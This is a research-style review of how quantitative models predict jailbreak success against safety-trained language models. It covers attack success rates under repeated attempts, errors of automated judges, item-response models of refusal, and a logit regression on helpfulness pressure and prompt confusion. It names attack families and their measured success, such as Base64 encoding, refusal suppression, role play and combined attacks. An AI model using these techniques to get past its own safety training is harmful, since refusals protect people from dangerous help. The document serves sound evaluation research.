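# How well quantitative models predict jailbreak success against safety-trained language models

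## Jailbreaks, success rates and what a predictive model has to do

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of documents, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it further to follow instructions. Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a violent crime. It usually consists of fine-tuning, which is continued training on a smaller set of examples, guided by people's preferences among answers or by feedback from another AI system. The model often still has the knowledge it would need to comply, which is why people try to get around its refusals.

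A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The request is the harmful task itself, and the prompt is the whole text the model receives, including anything the attacker has added to the request, such as a fictional setting or an unusual encoding. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of why safety training fails, makes the same distinction. In its definition, the attacker wants an on-topic answer to a prompt P that the model would refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead.

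Companies often use the word "jailbreak" more broadly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Those safeguards include safety training, but also classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls and offline monitoring. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review for policymakers, says developers are adopting this kind of layering as a strategy called defence-in-depth. An experiment on a commercial product measures all the layers together, while an experiment on a bare model with downloadable weights comes closer to measuring safety training alone. There is no obvious reason to expect a formula fitted to one to hold for the other.

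### From one answer to a success rate

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak experiment as a pipeline. An attacker, usually a program, turns a request into a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge marks the answer 1 for a successful jailbreak or 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests in a fixed list that the judge marks 1.

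Researchers have to define success before they measure it. Wei and colleagues labelled responses as refusals, on-topic answers to the original request, or "unclear", which covered everything else, such as responses where the model had misunderstood the prompt. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, because they wanted to know whether the attack got past the refusal. A judge that counted only usable instructions as success could easily give a lower rate for the same answers. Judges do disagree, so an ASR means little without a description of the judge.

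In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories, to eight models, first in plain words and then wrapped in known attacks. The judge marked 11.08% of the answers to the plain requests as unsafe and 18.65% of the answers to the attacks. The attacks therefore added about 7.6 percentage points, much less than the 18.65% figure alone would suggest.

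The benchmark also divides unsafe answers by all answers, whereas ASR as defined above divides successful requests by all requests. The two figures can differ when there are several attempts per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider the term ASR misleading because it suggests the fraction of attacks that work, while the usual figure is the fraction of the attacker's goals that at least one attack achieves.

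### Ten requests, five attempts each

Suppose an attacker makes five attempts at each of ten requests, with the following (invented) outcome.

| Request | Successes in five attempts | First success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | attempt 1 |
| B | 2 | attempt 1 |
| C | 2 | attempt 2 |
| D | 1 | attempt 2 |
| E | 1 | attempt 4 |
| F, G, H, I, J | 0 each | none |

Ten of the fifty attempts (20%) succeed. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The first attempt succeeds on requests A and B, so ASR@1 is 20%. The second adds C and D, so ASR@2 is 40%, and ASR@5 is 50%. The survival rate is 1 minus ASR@N, so it is 50% after five attempts.

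These counts give an estimate of the per-attempt probability p, the chance that a single attempt on a given request succeeds, which nobody observes directly. Four successes in five attempts suggest that p is around 0.8 for request A, though five attempts is a very small sample. If attempts are independent and p stays fixed, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 0.01, where the chance of at least one success rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90, although no single attempt has become more effective. Independence is a fair assumption if the attacker draws fresh variants at random, but it fails if the attacker uses each answer to write the next prompt.

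For a list of requests, the expected survival rate is the average of (1 − p)^N over the requests. Averaging p first gives the wrong answer when p varies between requests. If every request in the table had p = 0.2, the expected ASR@5 would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, well above the 50% in the example. An attack that always worked on two requests and never on the other eight would also have an average p of 0.2, but its ASR would stay at 20% however large N is. How fast ASR@N climbs depends on how p is spread across requests, which ASR@1 does not measure.

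Requests F to J are the main difficulty, because zero successes in five attempts are compatible with many values of p. If p = 0.05, the chance of seeing no success is 77% over five attempts but less than 1% over a hundred. If p = 0.0001, five attempts will almost certainly all fail, and there is a 99% chance that a hundred will too. The table does not distinguish these cases, yet ASR@100 would be close to 100% if F to J all had the higher value of p and close to 50% if they all had the lower one. A predictive model therefore has to assume how p is distributed among requests with no successes so far, and much of the disagreement between published models is about this assumption.

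### Why predict a rate that one could measure

Researchers predict jailbreak success mostly because measuring it directly costs too much. Trying a single attack a thousand times on each of 264 requests, on eight models, would produce more than two million answers, each of which would have to be judged. Feng and colleagues call direct measurement at large N often prohibitively expensive. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* that an evaluation often needs thousands of prompts across many categories of harm, and that developers have to repeat it for each new configuration, whether they changed the model's weights or only its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation).

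The space of possible attacks is larger still. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of current models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counted more than 10^8 distinct variants that could be built from 67 known techniques. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together.

Their leaderboard also shows why comparing models requires some prediction. They estimated the cost of finding one jailbreak that succeeds on more than 75% of requests in a domain of misuse, and in July 2026 the estimates differed between models by a factor of over a hundred. They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a statistical lower bound on the cost. Any finite test with zero successes can give only a bound, and a tester who wants an estimate needs some way to predict the results of untested attempts.

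In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process daily. If one in a million queries of a certain kind draws a harmful answer, a test with a thousand such queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching even one case, while a billion of them would produce around a thousand harmful answers. Jones and colleagues ask whether any of 100,000 jailbreaks will work on a model, given only a sample of 100 that failed. Because the attempts are different queries rather than repeated tries at one request, the relevant spread is that of p across queries.

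### What could go into the formula

Wei and colleagues proposed two of the candidate factors: safety training fails where it conflicts with the model's other objectives, and where a prompt lies outside the material that safety training covered. These can be measured as helpfulness pressure (how strongly a prompt makes complying look like what the model was trained to do) and prompt confusion (how far the prompt's form is from the prompts that safety training covered). One account combines them with the strength of safety training in a three-factor regression. The number of attempts is an obvious candidate, and so is the request itself, since some requests are harder to get answered than others. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, add the attack's internal settings, such as the number of conversation rounds it uses. Other researchers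 look at the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, or at the capability gap, which is the difference between the benchmark scores of the attacking model and the target. The target's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute as it reads a prompt) and the behaviour of similar models are also candidates, and using them requires no theory of the attack.

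A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of such factors can fall outside that range. The usual solution is to add them on the scale of the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the natural logarithm of the odds and can take any value. The logit is 0 at p = 0.5 and about −4.6 at p = 0.01. Raising it by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.027. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes safety training as raising the log-odds of safe answers against unsafe ones, so a logit formula for jailbreak success would subtract a term for it.

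Many researchers instead model the effect of repeated attempts with a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If the survival rate follows a power law in N, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the survival rate by the same factor. For example, a survival rate of 50% after 10 attempts and 25% after 100 would fall to 12.5% after 1,000, and these points would lie on a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. If all requests had the same value of p, a survival rate of 50% after 10 attempts would fall to about 0.1% after 100. If some requests are much harder than others, one would expect a slow decline like that of the power law.

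Some predictors output only a score for each prompt, with higher scores for prompts more likely to succeed. AUROC, a common measure of how well these scores separate successes from failures, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect sorting. With two successes and eight failures there are sixteen such pairs, and a score that orders twelve of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving accurate probabilities would leave it unchanged but make the predicted ASR half what it should be.

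### Four tests of a prediction

The easiest test of a formula is whether it reproduces the data it was fitted to. A formula that fails this test is unlikely to predict new data any better. Passing is only weak evidence that it will predict well, because a formula with enough adjustable terms can match pure noise, and two formulas that agree closely up to a hundred attempts can diverge soon after.

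Extrapolating to more attempts is harder. The requests, attack, target and judge stay the same, and only N grows. Feng and colleagues, for instance, fit a model to 100 attempts per request and check its predictions for 1,000. The test is harder when the extrapolation goes further and when more requests are still unbroken at the end of the fitting data. If nearly all have been broken by then, there is little left for the model to get wrong.

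Predicting the average ASR on a new list of requests from the same source takes only a good estimate of how p is distributed. To predict which individual unseen requests will succeed, the formula needs some measurable feature of each request or prompt. Even the average can be predicted only within limits. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters describe one set of requests under one combination of attacker, target and judge, and may change if the set does. Duplicate requests can also distort the test. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list, to avoid its duplicates and near-duplicates. A random split of the full list can leave near copies on both sides, which makes the held-out requests less new than they look.

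The hardest test for a formula is to predict results for an attack or target model that was not used to fit it. Helm and colleagues tested this for target models by randomly dividing 79 models, 200 times over, into 50 for fitting and 29 for prediction. They compared the results with two simple baselines, the average ASR of the 50 known models and the average of those from the same provider. The provider average is the more important comparison because models from one company may well share much of their safety training. A random division therefore often leaves a close relative of the "unseen" model among the known ones, and a formula that cannot beat the provider average may have learned little more than which company made the model. Past attacks are also a biased sample of new ones. Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because providers patch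 the ones that circulate widely, and they adapted the published methods before testing them. A formula that passed every test on older attacks may therefore predict new ones poorly.

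## How the measured success rate depends on the judge and on how attempts are counted

Researchers can test a prediction of jailbreak success only against a measured rate, which depends a great deal on how they measure it. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on their 50 AdvBench requests against three small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download): Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They then applied three judges to the responses.

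Their keyword judge counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, gives each answer a risk score and counts scores above 0.5. The rubric judge is a language model, Qwen3-30B, that follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a published rubric. It gives refusals a score of 0 and rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) they are. The score is (s + c − 2)/8 and has to exceed 0.5, so an answer rated 3 on both scales just fails. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

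| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by another model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
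| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples in the prompt (ICA) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. The judges differ in more than strictness, since the classifier scored nested fiction at 0% and the rubric scored it at 37.3%. Keyword matching and the classifier rank the eight attacks fairly similarly (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse), but the rubric's ranking correlates negatively with both.

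The order of the target models was much more stable. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable under every judge, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. The success rates still varied a lot between judges. Vicuna's average was 87% under the keyword judge, 28% under the classifier and 47% under the rubric.

The scores in the rubric column can't be treated as ground truth either, because Nguyen and colleagues did not check that judge against independent human labels, and they used the same Qwen3-30B to write the persuasive prompts and guide PAIR.

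### How a judge's errors enter the rate

If a judge's error rates are known, their effect on the measured rate is easy to calculate. Let α be the true share of attempts that succeed. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

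TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true jailbreak success rate of 0.50. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system's answers, so the measured rate is 0.46. It has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second system's answers, so the measured rate is 0.60. The judge is 80% accurate on both, so good overall accuracy is not enough to make a comparison fair.

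Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used judges with human labels. One of the two test sets contained 330 answers that were not outright refusals, of which humans had labelled 73 as successes. The best judge, JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions, was 95.2% accurate with an FPR of 3.9%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate, but about 35% of the answers it marked as successes were failures according to the human labels. Both judges used the same underlying language model, so the difference comes from their design. (Marking every answer a failure would have been 78% accurate.)

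In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models. They found that four common judges performed close to chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers. One judge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. However, the humans labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded obvious refusals, so the judges' accuracy over all answers would presumably be much higher.

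The attack success rate over N attempts (ASR@N) depends on the flagged answers, because a single flag is enough to count a request as broken. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest ASR. After they multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that were truly harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest. Using several judges did not reliably solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

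False positives also accumulate over attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge had a false positive rate of 1% and its errors were independent, it would wrongly record a successful jailbreak for about 39.5% of requests after 50 failed attempts at each.

### How the number of attempts changes a comparison

Even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate would depend on how many attempts each attack gets. In the main benchmark, nested fiction got one answer per request from Vicuna and succeeded on 32% of requests under the rubric. Rewriting got five parallel searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed nested fiction five answers and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds. Nested fiction rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, reversing their ranking. The researchers caution that this change also gave rewriting fewer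 starting points, so the number of answers alone may not explain the reversal.

The nested fiction result also gives a rough check on the formula for independent attempts. If every request had a 0.32 probability of success per attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed on 85% of requests. The observed rate was lower, at 66%, as we would expect if some requests are much harder than others, but a single run on 50 requests is weak evidence.

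Repeating a plain request can produce a successful answer without any attack. When asked each of the 50 plain requests once, Llama 2 gave no successful answers under any of the three judges. When Nguyen and colleagues asked each request 100 times at an ordinary sampling temperature of 0.8, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% under the keyword judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. An informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. Some of the answers that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent.

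Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that counted attempts differently for two attacks. It reported success rates of 89% for one and 31% for the other, but the higher figure used the best of 392 answers per request and the lower used one answer. In their own experiments on Llama 2, the single-answer success rate stayed near 20% over most sampling settings, while the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, and others became less likely to succeed. The average chance of success per answer hardly changed, but it was spread more evenly across requests, which raised the best-of-49 rate.

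Trying several settings of one attack is another way of adding attempts. Maple and colleagues, who argue against reporting only one configuration, tested 36 settings of an encoding attack on 100 requests to Mistral-7B. The success rate was 16% for the average setting, 81% for the best setting, and 100% when a request counted as a success if any setting worked on it.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers state what counts as a success and whether the ASR counts answers or requests. When comparing attacks, researchers should match the number of answers, include a baseline that repeats the plain request equally often, and record search streams, stopping rules and calls to helper models. They should also validate judges on several attacks, languages and answer styles, and if possible use judges that are independent of the attack. The recommendation to report success at several budgets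 is the most useful one for anyone fitting a formula.

### Why an attack can score 80% and fail half the time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at the chip company Qualcomm, describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in only five of ten repeated attempts on an open model, although the attack that produced it had a published attack success rate (ASR) of 80% on a closed model. This opening example covers only one prompt, and the two figures come from different models. But even on the same model, an attack could have an ASR of 80% while one of its prompts worked only half the time.

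A published attack success rate (ASR) often counts a request as broken if any of several prompts works, whereas repeating a saved prompt measures how reliable that one prompt is. If an attack finds a prompt that works half the time for 80 of 100 requests, its ASR is 80%, but sending each saved prompt once more would succeed on only about 40 requests. The repeat rate can be much lower. If an attack tries 20 variants of each request and each variant has an 8% chance of working per attempt, at least one works on 81% of requests, but the successful prompt will work again only 8% of the time.

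The strictest count requires every attempt to succeed, which has probability p^k for k independent attempts at one request. If the success frequencies in the earlier ten-request example are the true probabilities, the expected success rate is 42% when one success in five attempts is enough, 20% for a single attempt, and 3.5% when all five must succeed. All three rates follow from the same ten values of p, so a model of how p is distributed can predict any of them, as long as its users know which one they are comparing it with.

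The main experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues address a narrower question, how much the judge's randomness affects the ASR. They ran four attacks on five models and required ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, to count a success. The ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points (from 96% to 80% for PAIR), and the attacks' ranking did not change. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's sampling temperature to 0, which makes its verdicts repeatable, so the judge's randomness caused it. That randomness does not explain why a target responds differently to the same prompt each time. The judge's effect could be very large at a temperature of 1, where one attack had a ten-verdict ASR of 32%, compared with 86% at temperature 0.

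### Strength of safety as a single number

A formula for jailbreak success usually needs some measure of how strongly the target model resists. Its score on a safety benchmark is the obvious candidate, but using that score makes sense only if the benchmark measures a single property. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, meets this condition. They used results from the public leaderboard HELM Safety for 81 models on 398 requests.

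They used item response models, which come from educational testing and separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the language models are the students and the requests are the questions, and a model passes if it responds safely. In the two-parameter version, the probability P that model i passes request j is given by

logit P = a × (θ − b),

where θ is the model's ability to refuse, b is the difficulty of the request, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The two parameters are a and b, which each request has for itself. When θ equals b, the model passes half the time. If θ is 1 above b, it passes 73% of the time when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

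A one-dimensional version gives each model a single θ for all requests. The three-dimensional version gives each model separate values for direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted both versions to a random 80% of the results and predicted the rest, repeating this five times. They compared the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes. A lower score is better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.693.

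The one-dimensional two-parameter model had a log-loss of 0.470, and the three-dimensional model had a log-loss of 0.258. That gap exaggerates the benefit of extra dimensions, because a simpler one-dimensional model, without a separate value of a for each request, reached 0.330. The best one-dimensional model, which adds a minimum pass probability for each request, reached 0.322. Going from 0.322 to 0.258 raises the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the actual outcome from about 72% to 77%, which is a consistent but not huge improvement.

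Copyright requests seem to account for much of the benefit of adding a second dimension. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on contextual ones, but ability on copyright requests correlated less with both, at 0.451 and 0.603 respectively. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends partly on whether it memorised the text. Without the copyright requests, a second dimension still helped in all five splits, but it reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. A single number therefore summarises refusal on the remaining requests tolerably well, but with systematic errors. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability differed detectably on 13 of the 398 requests, but on only one when matched on ability within each of the three request groups.

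The held-out results came from models and requests that also appeared in the fitting data, so the test does not establish how well three dimensions would predict a new model's results. The scores came from HELM's two language-model judges, and scores from HarmBench's own classifier could have a different structure.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 requests. Among attempts that drew any answer, an automated search succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Claude Fable 5 (9.7%). A single persuasive rewording succeeded on 3.1% of answered attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.7% against Fable 5. A formula with a single strength term for each model and one for each attack cannot fit all four figures, because it would require the same gap in logits between the two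 models for both attacks.

### Carrying a fitted model over to another judge

If a formula fits well under one judge, its ranking of models or attacks is the part most likely to hold under another, provided the new judge makes similar errors across all the models or attacks ranked. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, a human agreed with the automatic judge on only 80% of 250 answers, but using the human labels reversed none of the main orderings. Translation attacks are the counterexample, because they produce the kind of answer that a keyword judge gets wrong.

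The curve against the number of attempts can keep its shape despite some judge errors. Suppose the original judge was accurate and the new one misses a fixed share of real successes but reports no false ones. Each per-attempt success probability p then falls to TPR × p, where TPR is the new judge's true positive rate. When p is small, the survival rate after N attempts is roughly what it was under the original judge after TPR × N attempts. On logarithmic axes the curve shifts sideways and keeps its slope, so the exponent of a power law stays the same.

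False positives distort ASR@N more than false negatives at large N, because it then depends mainly on requests with very small p, for which even rare false positives can outnumber real successes. With an FPR of 1% and independent errors, a request with p = 0.0001 appears to have a p of about 0.01, and its chance of at least one recorded success in 100 attempts rises from 1% to 64%. No request can then appear to have a p much below 0.01, so the survival rate must eventually fall about as fast as 0.99^N or faster, even if the true curve is a power law. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would distort the curve less predictably.

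Absolute success rates carry over least well from one judge to another. Franco gave 6,840 apparent successes to a panel of five frontier models, which individually judged between 20.0% and 66.5% of them harmful. Counting an attempt as a success only if all five models judged it harmful, rather than at least one, lowered the success rate from 10.39% to 1.37% for Opus 4.8, from 4.45% to 0.82% for Fable 5 and from 9.91% to 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 went from a higher rate than Fable 5.1 to a lower one. The drops also differ in logits (2.1, 1.7 and 0.9 respectively), so adjusting only the constant term of a logit formula would not convert one judge's rates into another's.

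Researchers who have human labels for a sample of answers can do better by solving the error formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, this correction turns both 0.46 and 0.60 back into 0.50. It needs separate error rates for each target and attack, and it applies to single attempts, so it must be applied before calculating ASR@N. It is also very imprecise when the true rate is much smaller than the FPR, as it is for the hardest requests.

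## Helpfulness pressure, prompt confusion and safety training in one regression formula

A simple way to turn an explanation of jailbreaks into a forecast is to give each supposed cause a number and add the numbers. The causes here are the two that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023.

Wei and colleagues called one failure mode of safety training "competing objectives". A prompt can set the model's training to predict text and follow instructions against its training to refuse. If a prompt tells the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase, instruction-following training favours writing the phrase. Text-prediction training then makes a refusal unlikely, because refusals hardly ever follow such openings in ordinary text. Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would fix this, because they thought the conflict came from the training objective. For example, OpenAI's objective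 for InstructGPT, which GPT-4 builds on, penalises the model for departing from its base version, so even safety training trades safety off against other goals.

The other reason is mismatched generalization, meaning that pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 can read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, but its safety training probably included few or no encoded requests. It may therefore answer a request in Base64 that it would refuse in English.

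This reference uses "helpfulness pressure" and "prompt confusion" as labels for measurable versions of these two ideas. Wei and colleagues built attacks based on each idea and counted how many succeeded, but they did not quantify either cause.

Their main test used 32 requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They sent each request in 30 forms, including the plain wording, to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both leading models at the time. They then labelled the answers by hand. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

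| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening required | 22% | 0% |
| Usual refusal wording forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| All three together | 56% | 66% |
| All three plus a style constraint | 69% | 84% |
| The same plus further constraints | 94% | 81% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |

Combined attacks did best on both models. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not seen when they designed the attacks, the two largest combinations succeeded 93% and 86% of the time with GPT-4, and 87% and 89% with Claude. The content of the pressure mattered too. On GPT-4, requiring a neutral greeting as the opening instead of an agreeable phrase cut the success rate from 22% to 6%, and reversing the rules about refusal wording cut it from 25% to zero.

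### Adding the factors on the logit scale

The simplest quantitative version of this account is

logit p = b0 + bH·H + bC·C − bS·S.

Here p is the per-attempt probability, H is helpfulness pressure, C is prompt confusion and S is the strength of safety training. The coefficients bH, bC and bS are the changes in the logit for a one-unit increase in each factor, and b0 is the logit when all three factors are zero.

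Suppose a plain request to some model has a logit of −4, or a 1.8% chance of success. Adding enough helpfulness pressure to raise the logit by 2 brings it to −2 and the probability to 12%, and adding enough confusion to raise it by 2 does the same. A prompt with both has a logit of 0 and a 50% chance of success. Each factor alone adds about 10 percentage points, so adding the probabilities would give only 22%. The formula can therefore predict that two factors together raise the success rate by much more than the sum of their separate effects, even without an interaction term.

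Safety training lowers the odds of success. If further training raises bS·S by 2, the combined attack's success rate falls from 50% to 12%, and the plain request's falls from 1.8% to about 0.25%. The first drop is much larger in percentage points, but the odds fall by the same factor in both cases, about 7.4.

This makes the formula fairly easy to refute. A given increase in H should multiply the odds of success by the same factor whatever C and S are. If two models differ only in S, attacks should rank in the same order on both, and the gap in logits between any two attacks should be the same. If bH and bC are positive, more pressure or more confusion should never lower the success rate. An interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, would contradict the formula. So would a threshold below which a factor has no effect or above which increasing it has no further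 effect.

The formula is harder to test because H, C and S have no accepted units. Doubling every value of H and halving bH leaves the predictions unchanged, so coefficients from studies that use different scales cannot be compared. Researchers also have to measure H and C without looking at the success rate, because if they call a prompt high-pressure when it works, the formula will fit well without predicting anything. C is also hard to measure because it is a distance from the safety training data, which companies rarely publish. To estimate bS, researchers need several models or several stages of one model's training, because with a single model bS·S is a constant that cannot be separated from b0.

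### Checking the sum against the 2023 results

The GPT-4 results allow a rough test that avoids the problem of units, because each attack's effect can be measured as a difference in logits. The plain request has a logit of about −3.4. The agreeable opening adds 2.2, the ban on refusal wording adds 2.3 and Base64 adds 2.8. If these effects simply add up, combining all three should give a logit of about 3.8, or success on 98% of requests. The observed figure was 56%.

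The sample is small, and the plain rate of 3% is a single request out of 32. But the plain rate would have to be about 16%, or five requests, for the sum to match the observed 56%. Unclear answers don't explain the difference either, since counting them all as successes would raise the observed rate only to about 66%. One plausible explanation is that both instruction-based attacks affect the opening words of the answer, so the second adds less. This overlap cannot fully explain the difference, though, because the ban on refusal wording and Base64 together should already give 84% without the other instruction.

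In another comparison from the same data, the formula's prediction is too low rather than too high. Encoding only the request in Base64 succeeded on 9% of requests, and asking only for an encoded answer succeeded on 6%. Adding the logits predicts 18% for both together, whereas the full attack reached 34%. This is weak evidence because the separate figures rest on three and two successes, but it suggests that lowering the predictions for all combined attacks would not be enough to correct the formula.

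The comparison between models is a bigger problem for the formula. AIM succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude, while the combination with one style constraint succeeded on 69% with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. A single difference in S can't explain both results. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless control request in that format. The formula would then need a separate S for each kind of attack, which fits the evidence from safety benchmarks that refusal has more than one dimension.

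Prompt confusion also helps a jailbreak only up to a point. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave an on-topic answer to only 3% of the Base64 prompts, and 91% of its answers were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 had the same trouble with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, where 62% of its answers were unclear. Success should therefore rise with C only while the model still understands the prompt, and fall after that. The turning point depends on the model's capability, which the formula leaves out.

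### A regression on human attempts

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, fitted a much richer logistic regression, but to categories of prompt rather than measured values of H, C and S. They had 26 experienced testers write 726 adversarial prompts. Half combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent that used the same strategy. They gave every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. Seventeen annotators rated the 2,904 answers for harm on a five-point scale, giving 47,408 ratings.

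The regression predicts the logit of success from the language model, the modality (text or text with image), the strategy, the type of harm and the way the image carried the request. It is a mixed model, so besides these fixed effects it includes random intercepts, which are adjustments for each prompt and each participant. The regression treats these adjustments as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero.

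The estimated probability of success for a typical prompt, averaged over the models, varied by strategy: 28.5% for role play, 18% for persuasive framing, 18% for priming the response, 15% for forbidding refusals, 9% for adding noise and 5% for telling the model to ignore its instructions. Only role play differed clearly from adding noise (by 1.43 logits, with a standard error of 0.41). Van Doren and Ford also list refusal suppression and persuasive framing among the effective strategies, but neither differed significantly from adding noise at the 5% level.

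A residual category did best, at 60%, and most of its prompts combined several strategies. That would agree with the 2023 finding about combinations, but there were only 14 such prompts, and the confidence interval runs from 13% to 94%.

Modality is where the additive formula fails. Van Doren and Ford had expected images to help the attacker, as mismatched generalization would suggest if safety training relied mostly on text. The estimates for a typical prompt were:

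| Model | With image | Text only | Change in logit for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 19.1% | +2.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.6% | 4.9% | +1.16 |
| Pixtral 12B | 69.7% | 73.3% | +0.18 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 42.5% | 21.3% | −1.00 |

Moving from an image to text multiplied the odds of success by about eleven on GPT-4o and cut them to about a third on Qwen VL Plus. A single coefficient for modality would average the effects across the four models into a modest advantage for text (0.69 in logits), which describes none of them well. The regression therefore includes a separate interaction term for each model. A new model would need its own term, and estimating it would require testing the model.

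### What the two variances mean

The random intercepts have a variance of 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for participants. For prompts, this is a standard deviation of 1.92 logits, so a prompt one standard deviation above average has nearly seven times the odds of success of an average prompt with the same strategy, modality and type of harm. If the average prompt succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation above average succeeds 43% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation below succeeds 1.6% of the time. For participants, the standard deviation is 0.66 logits, and the same calculation gives a range of only 5% to 18%.

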